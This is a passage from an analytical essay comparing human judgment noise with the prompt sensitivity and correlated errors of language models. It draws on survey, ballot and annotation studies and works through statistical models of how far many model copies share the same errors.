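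There is much less evidence about people, because Tjuatja and colleagues gave none of the altered questions to people, as they acknowledge. They expect misspellings not to change people's answers, and the only work they cite for this is Graham Rawlinson's research on how letter position affects word recognition. People's ability to recognise scrambled words is good evidence that they could understand the question, but weaker evidence that they would give the same answer, since a respondent who has to decipher every line might tire and pick the first option. I would guess that a few swapped letters wouldn't change most people's answers about drones, but this study can't confirm it. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so Hua and colleagues' objection to rigid scoring could apply here too.

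The study's comparison with people is better supported for the five biases, where the human evidence is extensive. Here the difference is reversed, and models fail to react as people do. On the questions about allowing and forbidding, the three base Llama 2 models shifted by 42 to 60 percentage points in the opposite direction from people. A tendency to answer "yes", or to pick option A, would be enough to produce this. The chat versions showed no significant shift on these questions. So some changes seem to affect people but not some models, which the original claim does not mention.

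### The same instructions for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether people ignore changes to a prompt. They used four labelling tasks, in which a reader assigns each text to a category based on how offensive it is, how polite it is, whether it is ironic, or what emotion it expresses. For each task they wrote a base prompt and around forty variants. Some variants, such as a typing error or a different order of labels, were neutral, meaning that the team expected people to disregard them. The team expected others, such as a new set of labels, to matter.

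Five open-weight models labelled each text 100 times under each variant. People then did two of the tasks, offensiveness and emotion, on about a tenth of the texts. Each task used the base prompt and nine variants, and ten annotators labelled each combination of prompt and text. Each annotator saw only one version of the prompt per task, so nobody could compare versions.

The team measured how far a variant moved the answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that chose label $i$ under the base prompt, $q_i$ the share under the variant, and $m_i$ the average of the two, then

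$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The score is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they diverge. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that people were more sensitive than models.

Ten answers are too few to estimate the share of people who would choose each label. Suppose 60% of all people would call a certain comment offensive whichever prompt they read. Ten people with the base prompt might split 7 to 3, and another ten with the variant 5 to 5. The divergence is then 0.021, although the prompt had no effect. With 100 answers on each side, chance might give 63 to 37 and 57 to 43, for a divergence of only 0.0019. Software often reports the square root of the divergence, which would be 0.14 for the small groups and 0.04 for the large ones, and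 the size of the published scores suggests that they are square roots too. The difference due to chance grows with the number of labels. For two groups of ten people who are equally likely to choose any of five labels, the square root averages about 0.3.

As a check on this, one variant changed the "or" before the last label to "and", which hardly anyone would expect to matter. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.10 on it, while people scored 0.31 and 0.32, about the same as on the other variants. Nearly all of the human average is therefore probably sampling error, and Li and colleagues also attribute the higher human figure to small samples.

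They put more weight on the spread of the scores. Models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.14, because some variants moved them a lot and others hardly at all. People's had a standard deviation of only 0.03, which makes people look steady. But sampling error keeps all the human scores high, and this hides real effects. The scores are square roots of divergences, so sampling error and a real shift combine roughly like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A real shift of 0.22, the models' average, would therefore raise a human score from 0.30 to only about 0.37. Just one of the 18 human scores was that high, so people probably did move less than the models on most variants, but the figure of 0.03 exaggerates the difference.

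A chi-square test suits the question better because it tests whether two groups differ by more than chance sampling would explain. The team ran it on the human answers for each variant, and 8 of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one. The table lists some of these results alongside the models' scores.

| Change to the prompt | Task | Models' scores (lowest to highest) | Did people's answers shift significantly? |
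|---|---|---|---|
| "and" for "or" before the last label | Offensiveness | 0.03–0.10 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.18–0.48 | Yes |
| Labels in a shuffled order | Emotion | 0.12–0.25 | No |
| "offensiv" for "offensive" in every label | Offensiveness | 0.09–0.51 | No |
| Almost every label misspelled | Emotion | 0.14–0.35 | Yes |
| Labels in capitals | Offensiveness | 0.11–0.45 | No |
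| Labels in capitals | Emotion | 0.04–0.20 | No |
| Request to be careful | Offensiveness | 0.04–0.15 | No |
| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.04–0.09 | Yes |
| Scale from 1 to 7 instead of five labels | Offensiveness | 0.35–0.57 | Yes |
| Synonyms for the labels | Emotion | 0.35–0.48 | Yes |

Two of the changes that people were supposed to ignore affected their answers. Reversing the list of labels shifted their ratings of offensiveness, and misspelling the labels shifted their choice of emotion. The emotion misspellings were severe, with errors in 12 of the 13 labels, including one that turned "pride" into a different word, "pried". The milder misspelling "offensiv" had no detectable effect on people, while one model, Falcon3-7B, scored 0.51. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than models, but this is a difference in degree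 rather than in kind.

Capital letters are the study's best evidence for a trigger that affects only models. People almost certainly noticed them, but their answers did not shift significantly in either task. A request to be careful did shift people's answers on the emotion task, but it was among the changes that affected models least.

I wouldn't rely heavily on any single row. The test treats the answers to different texts as independent, but each annotator labelled about twenty texts, so a few unusually harsh raters in one group could shift many results together. This makes significance too easy to reach. Ten answers per text can also miss a modest shift, so a missing effect does not prove indifference. The results do not always hold across tasks either. For example, the request to be careful had no significant effect on ratings of offensiveness.

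The study also compared the models with one another. For each pair, the team ranked the variants by how far they moved each model and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Every correlation was positive, from 0.41 to 0.98. On the emotion task all of them were at least 0.82, although the five models come from three different developers. A change that disturbs one model is therefore a fairly good guide to what disturbs another. (The rankings concern only the size of the shift, so two models can react strongly to the same variant and move towards different labels.)

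People fit this pattern less well. Ranking the nine variants shown to people by their chi-square values and by the models' average score gives a correlation of about 0.7 for offensiveness and 0.3 for emotion. Noise in the human data would lower these correlations even if the true rankings agreed, and there are only nine variants. But replacing the labels had the largest effect on both people and models. People's and models' answers were also more alike when both received the same version of the prompt, which suggests that some changes shift them in the same direction.

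### How layout moves people

Annotators paid to read instructions may be more careful than people are elsewhere. Studies of questionnaires and elections have much larger samples, and some examine changes as slight as a blank space.

Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2004), in *Spacing, Position, and Order*, tested whether the layout of an online survey affects the answers. One experiment used a scale of five options from "far too much" to "far too little", followed by "don't know" and "no opinion". In one version, all seven appeared in a single column. The visual midpoint was the fourth option, "too little", but the midpoint in meaning was the third, "about the right amount". In other versions, a space or a line separated the last two options from the rest, which put both midpoints at "about the right amount". For most questions, answers in the single column shifted towards the visual midpoint.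 The space also led more people to choose "don't know" or "no opinion".

This is close to the insurer's blank line. The words were the same in every version, but a gap between two buttons changed the opinions people reported. The researchers proposed that people treat the middle of a list as the typical answer and use it as a reference point. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the order of the options. People took longer when the order was illogical, and more of them chose "it depends" when it was in the middle.

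The evidence for the spacing effect is not very solid. Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First*, reran both experiments while tracking participants' eyes. In the single column, people looked longer at "too little" than at "about the right amount". But "too little" was also the most popular answer in every version, and people have to look at an option to select it. Their attention did not shift significantly towards the lower end of the scale, and separating "don't know" and "no opinion" did not draw more attention to them. Höhne and colleagues had only about 45 people per version, too few to rule out a modest effect, and they suggest that the layout may influence only a small share of respondents. The results on order held up better, as people read more options and went back to them more often when the order was illogical.

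Order effects are also the best-documented layout effect outside the laboratory, because some places randomize the order of names on a ballot or rotate it between districts. A candidate's merits therefore cannot explain an advantage from being listed first. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) analysed more than 29,000 local elections in California with random ballot order and found that candidates of every group they examined gained from the first position. According to Ho and Imai (2008), major-party candidates generally gain one to three percentage points, candidates in nonpartisan races gain three, and minor-party candidates may double their share of the vote. Koppell and Steen, in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City, where the order rotated by precinct. In 71 of 79 contests, candidates did best when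 listed first, and in seven of those the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.

MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects* notes that most of these studies look only at the first position, so the gap between first and second may be small. The direction of the effect can also depend on the medium. When interviewers read options aloud, the later ones may gain instead, and Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues found that some types of question are especially prone to this. Even with these limits, people do not simply disregard presentation, since the order of names gives voters no information about the candidates but still moves enough votes to decide an election.

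### Separate, nested or overlapping

Some of the same triggers affect both people and models. Order affects voters, survey respondents, annotators and all five of the models that Li and colleagues tested. Wording is another shared trigger. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning moved a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. It draws a parallel with survey questions, where small changes of phrasing can shift people's answers. People and models also often waver over the same material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that prompt changes tend to matter more on texts that human coders disagree about.

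In the survey results, several models failed to react to wording that is known to influence people. This counts against the view that models react to everything that influences people and to much else, which would make them the same sort of judge as people but with a lower threshold. A medical study also counts against it. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 36 medical students and four models different versions of the same patient cases and asked three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Some versions changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. Others turned the case into a dialogue between a doctor and a patient, or into a summary of that dialogue.

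The dialogues and summaries affected the students far more than they affected the models. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often, while the models' average recommendations barely changed. But it is not clear that the students were wrong to respond this way. GPT-4 wrote the dialogues and summaries, and Gourabathina and colleagues note that it may have left out or obscured clinical details. If the students read about fewer symptoms, they were right to be less concerned.

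Their opposite result, that gender and style moved the models more than the students, is weaker than it looks. They measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. The models almost never recommended managing at home. A model that told every patient to come in would be perfectly stable, since it would give the same answer to both versions of every case. Its mutual information would still be zero, because an answer that never varies predicts nothing. The models' low scores may therefore reflect their caution rather than any sensitivity to gender or style.

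The best-supported view is that some triggers of inconsistency affect both people and models, while others affect only one. The clearest examples of the latter are triggers that only one of them can detect. A trailing space changes the tokens a model receives but is invisible to a human reader. Hot weather and a bad night's sleep can affect a human assessor, but the claim file contains no trace of them for the model to read. Other changes can be detected by both but seem to matter more to one, such as capital letters for models and perhaps a request to be careful for people. The evidence on these changes is patchy, and some of the differences may be differences of degree.

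Some triggers of machine inconsistency differ in kind from those of human noise, mainly the ones that come from how software encodes text. An insurer experienced in designing forms would know that the order of options and the wording of questions can affect people's answers, and both can affect a model's answers too. But that experience would give the insurer no reason to check whether a space after a colon also affects the model's answers.

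## Errors shared by every copy of a model

Adding a space after a colon in a prompt can change a model's valuation of a claim, and the same change can occur at every office that sends that prompt to the same model. Machine errors may therefore differ from human errors in how widely they are shared, as well as in what triggers them. People share some errors too, so a fair comparison needs a measure of how much errors overlap within any group of judges, human or machine.

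### Four parts of one error

Suppose a copy of a model values a water-damage claim. Its error is its valuation minus the correct payment, which is the sum of four parts:

$$e_{ipk} = b + c_i + d_{ip} + s_{ipk}$$

Here $i$ is the case, $p$ the prompt and $k$ the copy.

- $b$ is the constant bias, the model's average error over all cases.
- $c_i$ is fixed by the case. For instance, the model may undervalue wooden floors however the prompt is worded.
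- $d_{ip}$ is fixed by the case and the prompt together, such as the effect of a blank line on this particular claim.
- $s_{ipk}$ is independent sampling noise, which differs from run to run.

Suppose the correct payment is 10,000 dollars and the four parts of one copy's error are +500, −1,200, +300 and −100. They sum to −500, so the copy estimates 9,500. A second copy with the same prompt has the same $b$, $c_i$ and $d_{ip}$. If its sampling noise is +200, it estimates 9,800. A third copy with an unrelated prompt still has the bias of +500 and the case part of −1,200, but its prompt part might be −400. With no sampling noise, it would then estimate 8,900.

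Each human assessor would have their own $b$ and $c_i$. Differences between assessors in $b$ are level noise, and differences in $c_i$ are pattern noise.

Splitting errors in this way is a simple use of generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing the variance of ratings among its sources. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses the theory to explain why repeating a run is a poor check on a model. Any error that comes from the model and prompt stays the same from run to run, so it can't show up as disagreement. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed at 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once other acceptable prompts and models counted as sources of error. Kishore also made every simulated model give longer answers higher scores, and none of the measures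 of agreement revealed this bias.

### What a thousand copies are worth

Averaging removes only the errors that judges do not share. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one judge's error across cases, leaving out the constant bias, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judges' errors on the same case. To get the variance of an average of $n$ judgments, add up $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$, and divide by $n^2$. The result is

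$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

More judges shrink the second term but not the first. The average of independent judgments would have a variance of $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of judgments, which is how many independent judgments would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However many judges there are, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

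Suppose the case part makes up 60% of the variance, the prompt part 25% and sampling noise 15%. Copies with the same prompt share the case and prompt parts, so $\rho$ is 0.85. Copies with unrelated prompts share only the case part, so $\rho$ is 0.60. For people, the table uses 0.07, which is close to the value implied by human labels discussed below. The last column assumes that one judge's error has a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars.

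| Judges | Correlation | Effective number, 10 judges | Effective number, 1,000 judges | Standard deviation of the average of 1,000 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with one prompt | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 922 |
| Copies with unrelated prompts | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 775 |
| People | 0.07 | 6.1 | 14.1 | 266 |
| Fully independent judges | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 32 |

A thousand copies given the same prompt are hardly more informative than one copy, and giving them unrelated prompts helps only a little. In the row for people, even a correlation of 0.07 makes a thousand judges only as informative as 14 independent ones. In every row, the constant bias adds further error.

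The shares in this example are invented, but correlations in real models can be as high. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt. Ten judgments were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

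Asking a model the same question again sometimes adds almost no information. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, asked GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions 1,200 times each, shuffling the options and leaving out the passage the questions were about. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Wrong answers are expected without the passage, but a thousand people guessing would probably not all choose the same option. Asking again cannot expose the errors that *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls self-consistent, where 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer.

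### One template, many claims

The correlation $\rho$ compares judges on a single case. An insurer with thousands of claims also has to consider the correlation between errors on different cases that share a prompt template. Some of the template's effect may be the same for every claim. For example, moving one field to the top of the form might raise every valuation by several hundred dollars.

Suppose that 5 of the 25 percentage points in the prompt part come from general shifts of this kind, and the other 20 from reactions specific to one claim. Across all the templates the insurer might have chosen, the errors on two different claims with the same template then have a correlation of 0.05. Even with a correlation this small, 10,000 claims are equivalent, by the formula for the effective number, to only about 20 independent ones for estimating the average error. The average error per claim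 would typically be about 224 dollars above or below the constant bias, which adds up to more than 2 million dollars over 10,000 claims. If the errors were independent, the typical difference would be 10 dollars per claim.

The correlation across copies matters most to a claimant who wants a second opinion, and the correlation across claims matters most for the insurer's accounts. One can be high while the other is low. In the example, offices with the same prompt make much the same error on a given claim (a correlation of 0.85), but errors on different claims are nearly unrelated (0.05).

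*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how ignoring the correlation across cases misleads researchers. Adding cases does not reduce the variance from the choice of prompt or judge model, but it does shrink the usual margin of error, so the margin becomes more misleading as the data grow. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

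### One assessor, duplicated a thousand times

Suppose a device could make a thousand exact duplicates of a human assessor, with the same memories, training and habits. The duplicates work in separate offices and value the same claim. If the original assessor undervalues wooden floors, so do they. Their valuations differ only through occasion noise, for example because one slept badly and another works above a noisy street. If occasion noise makes up 15% of the variance of the assessor's errors, the correlation between the duplicates' errors is 0.85. A thousand duplicates are then worth 1.2 independent judgments, the same as the copies of the model with one prompt.

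The high correlation among copies would therefore arise for any judge, human or machine, whose errors are mostly consistent. Consulting a thousand copies of a model amounts to consulting one judge a thousand times, whereas a thousand people are separate judges. Much of the difference disappears if we compare the model with one person consulted many times.

Some of it remains. A stray space in the file would leave all thousand duplicates unmoved, but it could shift every copy of the model. The duplicates would also start to drift apart on their first day, as they met different claims and colleagues, whereas every request to a model version starts from the same weights. (Software can give each copy notes from its earlier work, but those notes are then part of the prompt.)

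An insurer can run a thousand copies of a model but cannot duplicate a human assessor. By the test of structure, which concerns who shares an error, these copies differ from any existing group of people. The difference comes from how organisations use models rather than how models judge. The nearest human equivalent is an office where one person decides every claim, but one person can handle only a limited number.

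### Models from different developers

If copying explained all shared errors, models trained separately by different companies should err about as independently as different people do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

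More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. On Helm, a regression by Kim and colleagues predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, and coming from the same company adds nearly 7.

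Models from different companies can make the same errors. When one Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Random choice is a poor stand-in for people, however. Multiple-choice tests usually include tempting wrong options, so people who err would probably also agree more than a third of the time, but the leaderboards have no human answers to check this against. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so two accurate models can give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. Bradley looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of them the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions were unusual, but they could explain some of the extra agreement among accurate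 models.

### Nine models and ten simulated people

Kohli (2026) compared models with people more directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. Kohli counted a model's answer as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

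The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judgments was

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Two other data sets gave effective numbers of 2.35 and 2.48. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 barely changed the first result, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

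Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. On the 51 pairs that every model got wrong, an average of 35% of people chose the models' answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

For people, Kohli reports an effective number of 5.79 on the first data set, and 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two. These figures come from simulated panels. For each pair of sentences, Kohli drew ten labels at random, in proportion to how often the hundred people had chosen each one, and scored them against the most common label. An effective number of 5.79 out of ten implies a correlation of about 0.08. At that correlation, nine people would be worth about 5.5 independent judgments, a fairer figure to compare with the nine models' 2.18.

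This shortcut is reasonable for a group of strangers. Human errors are correlated because people tend to err on the same difficult pairs, and the random draws preserve that correlation. Colleagues from one office probably have more in common than strangers.

The scoring is a bigger problem because it treats the majority's answer as correct. A mistake that most people make counts as right, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The human figure therefore shows how often individuals depart from the majority together, but it cannot capture biases that most people share.

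The figure for models also depends on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three collections of questions. By Kohli's method, all 32 together were worth about two judgments. In reproducing the full spread of human labels, they did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people. A third measure, based on how varied the models' departures from the human labels were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. All of these figures are far below 32, but saying that models are worth "two votes" is clear only if the measure is specified.

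### Fewer errors or less correlated errors

Kohli's models are no longer the strongest available, but newer ones do not seem to err more independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, where the better response is already labelled. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three judgments together gave only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

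It does not follow that the stronger models are wrong together more often. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split shared error into two terms. If two models err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. With the averages from Hossain and colleagues, the formula gives an overlap of about 5% for two of the stronger models and 16% for two of the open ones. The stronger models make far fewer errors, but when one of them is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the open models.

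Gorbett and colleagues applied the formula to 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers to read most of the verdicts from the models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

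A hypothetical example shows why the gain is so small. If two models each err on 10% of cases, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3% of cases. Halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. The experiments are consistent with this. The classifiers shared fewer errors than the models' own answers did (9.1% against 13.3%), almost entirely because they were more accurate. This matters for the test of equal error rates, because greater accuracy can make shared errors rarer without lowering the correlation.

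Wrong labels could inflate the correlation of 0.56 among the stronger models, because label errors have a larger effect when models seldom err. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each model independently erred on 4% of the pairs, the models would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and the measured correlation would be about 0.46 even though their real errors were uncorrelated. On a second collection, about safety, the three models matched the labels only 71% of the time, and the correlation was 0.60. With so much disagreement, it is hard to tell whether the models shared an error or gave defensible answers that differed from the annotators'.

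Some shared errors come from the instructions and software around the models. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four open-weight models search 15,600 annual company filings for numerical limits in debt contracts. All four read the same selected passages under the same rules. When Gun changed one rule to count attached contracts as well as the main document, the share of filings flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points for every model. Disagreement between the models changed by at most 0.3 points, so a reviewer who checked only the disagreements would not have noticed that the rule mattered.

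Gun then checked a sample of the filings in which no model had found a limit, and estimated that about 5% did contain one. All 16 misses in the sample came from shared rules, such as those for selecting passages. Gun compares the models to four witnesses looking through the same window. People given the same passages and rules would presumably have missed many of the same limits, so this kind of shared error is not specific to machines.

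### Whether people share as much

People also learn from the same textbooks, follow the same professional fashions and grow up with the same prejudices. They may therefore share far more error than a correlation of 0.07 or 0.08 suggests, and models may have learned some of their own shared errors from people.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) supports this view. People and 46 open-weight models tended to fail on similar problems about everyday causes and effects. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers correlated with individual people's answers about as strongly as people's answers did with each other.

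*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier work by Mannes and colleagues on other questions. The comparison is unfair to the models. A forecasting error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a large error in the same direction. Two people who independently answered 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

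*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compares the forecasts themselves and also finds them highly correlated among leading models, but good forecasters would make similar forecasts even if they shared no errors. Spiro's data offer some support for the idea that models learned biases from people. Across five topics, the models' average errors correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, though five topics are too few to put much weight on this.

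The objection matters because the effective number of judgments depends heavily on the correlation. If people's errors had a correlation of 0.3, a thousand people would be equivalent to 3.3 independent judgments instead of 14, only about twice the number for a thousand copies with unrelated prompts. None of these studies compared a fixed group of people with a group of models on the same cases, scored against an answer independent of both. Until a study does this, the difference between people and separately trained models could be only one of degree.

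Copies of a model have more errors in common than people do. People share some errors because they share a culture, but each person also has errors that most others don't. If one assessor undervalues claims with handwritten receipts, the error affects only the claims that assessor handles, and another assessor may overvalue such claims. A model with the same quirk undervalues them at every desk where a copy is running.

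## How far anyone can predict which change will matter

An error that every copy of a model shares does less harm if somebody predicts it. If an insurer knew that its model undervalued claims with handwritten receipts, it could send those claims to a person. If it knew that a new separator would lower the model's valuations, it could keep the old separator. Machine inconsistency has a reputation for being hard to predict, but people are not easy to predict either, so the comparison depends on what someone is trying to predict.

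### Three things to predict

An insurer could try to predict that some harmless-looking change to its form will alter some valuations. It could also try to predict which kinds of change or claim cause the most trouble on average, or what will happen in a single case, such as whether moving one field will turn a particular claimant's payment into a rejection.

Human judgment is also unpredictable in single cases. If judges are harsher on hot days, a lawyer can expect slightly longer sentences over a summer, but can't tell whether the heat will add a month to one client's sentence. Candidates usually gain a few points from being listed first on the ballot, but nobody can identify the voters who were swayed by the order.

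It is also safe to predict that some irrelevant change will affect the judgments of both people and models. But people are bad at estimating how much it will matter, as one insurer found when it measured its own noise.

The alleged difference must therefore be in the averages. The claim is that we can predict roughly when and where people will go wrong from ordinary experience of them, but have no comparable basis for predicting this about models.

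### The argument from experience

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, make this argument. It rests on four premises:

- People err at the edge of what they know, so their errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong.
- People's errors rise and fall with conditions such as tiredness and distraction.
- People who err often show signs of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus tends to answer "I don't know".
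- Models' errors do not cluster around subjects, and models are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

They conclude that checks designed for human error, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments, only partly suit models. Their short essay offers no data for its premises.

The premise that people err at the edge of their knowledge fits mistakes made out of ignorance better than it fits judgment noise. Judges whose sentences for the same case differ by years are working at the centre of their expertise, as are insurance assessors who disagree. Neither group signals these disagreements by saying "I don't know". This weakens the contrast with machines, because human noise is harder to foresee than human errors in calculus.

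The premise about conditions holds for people on average. A model doesn't get tired, and the nearest equivalent to fatigue is probably server load, which customers can't see.

In *Brittlebench*, errors concentrated on particular questions, so the premise that errors are scattered is false if taken literally. If a model were equally likely to fail on every question, it would get each one right about equally often, but differences between questions made up roughly half of the variance or more. Romanou and colleagues also found that this share depends on the test. Differences between questions accounted for most of the variance on four of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, but prompt changes accounted for more than half on MMLU and GPQA. These results don't show that models fail where a person would expect, since a model could fail reliably on a question that any child can answer.

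A model's confidence can mean either how certain it says it is or the probabilities it computes for its next token. Those probabilities give some indication of how stable an answer is. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that earlier work on a measure called PromptSensiScore found that a model's answers are more stable across prompts when its confidence during decoding is higher.

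Schneier and Sanders concede that poll wording changes people's answers too, and that some models, perhaps like people, remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. They also concede that some of the tricks that get models to break their rules resemble ordinary confidence tricks, such as pretending to be someone else. Other tricks would fool no human, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of keyboard symbols. Their argument still holds for changes like these, which people do not react to and therefore have no experience of.

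### Whether format effects follow rules

Someone without that experience could still learn the rules by experiment, if there are any. To look for rules about prompt format, Sclar and colleagues scored 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks with Llama 2 7B, then grouped the formats by one feature at a time. If the separator mattered by itself, formats with a colon should score in a different range from formats with a dash. They called two choices for a feature weakly different if the middle halves of their scores did not overlap, and strongly different if their ranges barely overlapped.

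At least two separators differed weakly on 43% of the tasks and strongly on 22%. For list numbering styles, such as letters or Roman numerals, the figures were 45% and 10%. Capital letters made a weak difference on 3% of tasks and a strong one on none, but they could matter a great deal within a particular format. On one task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71%. On another, changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals raised it from 37% to 44%, so a rule such as "avoid capitals" would have helped on the first task and hurt on the second.

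The team also tested whether successive small edits keep moving accuracy in the same direction. They made one small edit to a format, then a second edit to the result, and measured accuracy before the edits and after each one. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4% of these chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. Three unrelated numbers would follow one of these patterns a third of the time, because two of their six possible orders are rising or falling. If each edit added its own independent effect, the figure would be about half. An edit that improves accuracy is therefore a poor reason to expect another to improve it further.

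Measurement error probably explains part of this result. Each accuracy score came from 250 questions, so chance could move it by a few points. About three quarters of single edits moved it by less than five points. The test also marked an answer correct only if it began with the expected text, the sort of rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise.

Results from one model also only weakly predict results from another. When a change of format reversed which of the two larger Llama 2 models scored higher, both the original lead and the reversed lead were statistically significant on 1,000 questions in 76% of cases, so most of these reversals were not due to sampling error.

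The effects are more predictable when changes are grouped into broad categories. For each of eight models, Romanou and colleagues took the most harmful change in each category and averaged the loss over six benchmarks. The worst damage to words, such as typing errors, lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 1.2 points or less for every model except GPT-5. Padding the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks lowered some models' scores by under two points and others' by more than 15. Somebody choosing an untested model could therefore expect heavy typing errors to lower its scores, but could not predict the effect of quotation marks.

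The effect of making more changes also depends on the kind of change. Adding more typing errors lowered the accuracy of two large open models fairly steadily. Adding more spaces or line breaks moved accuracy slightly and irregularly, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops.

Even someone who knew the effect of every single change could not predict from that alone what happens when changes occur together. The team applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and checked that the second change did not overwrite the first. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone, and few pairs cancelled out. The order of the two changes also affected the result, partly because it can alter the final text. For example, adding quotation marks and then spaces puts the spaces outside the marks, while the reverse order puts them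 inside. The test covered one model and one benchmark, so it does not show how common such interactions are in stronger models.

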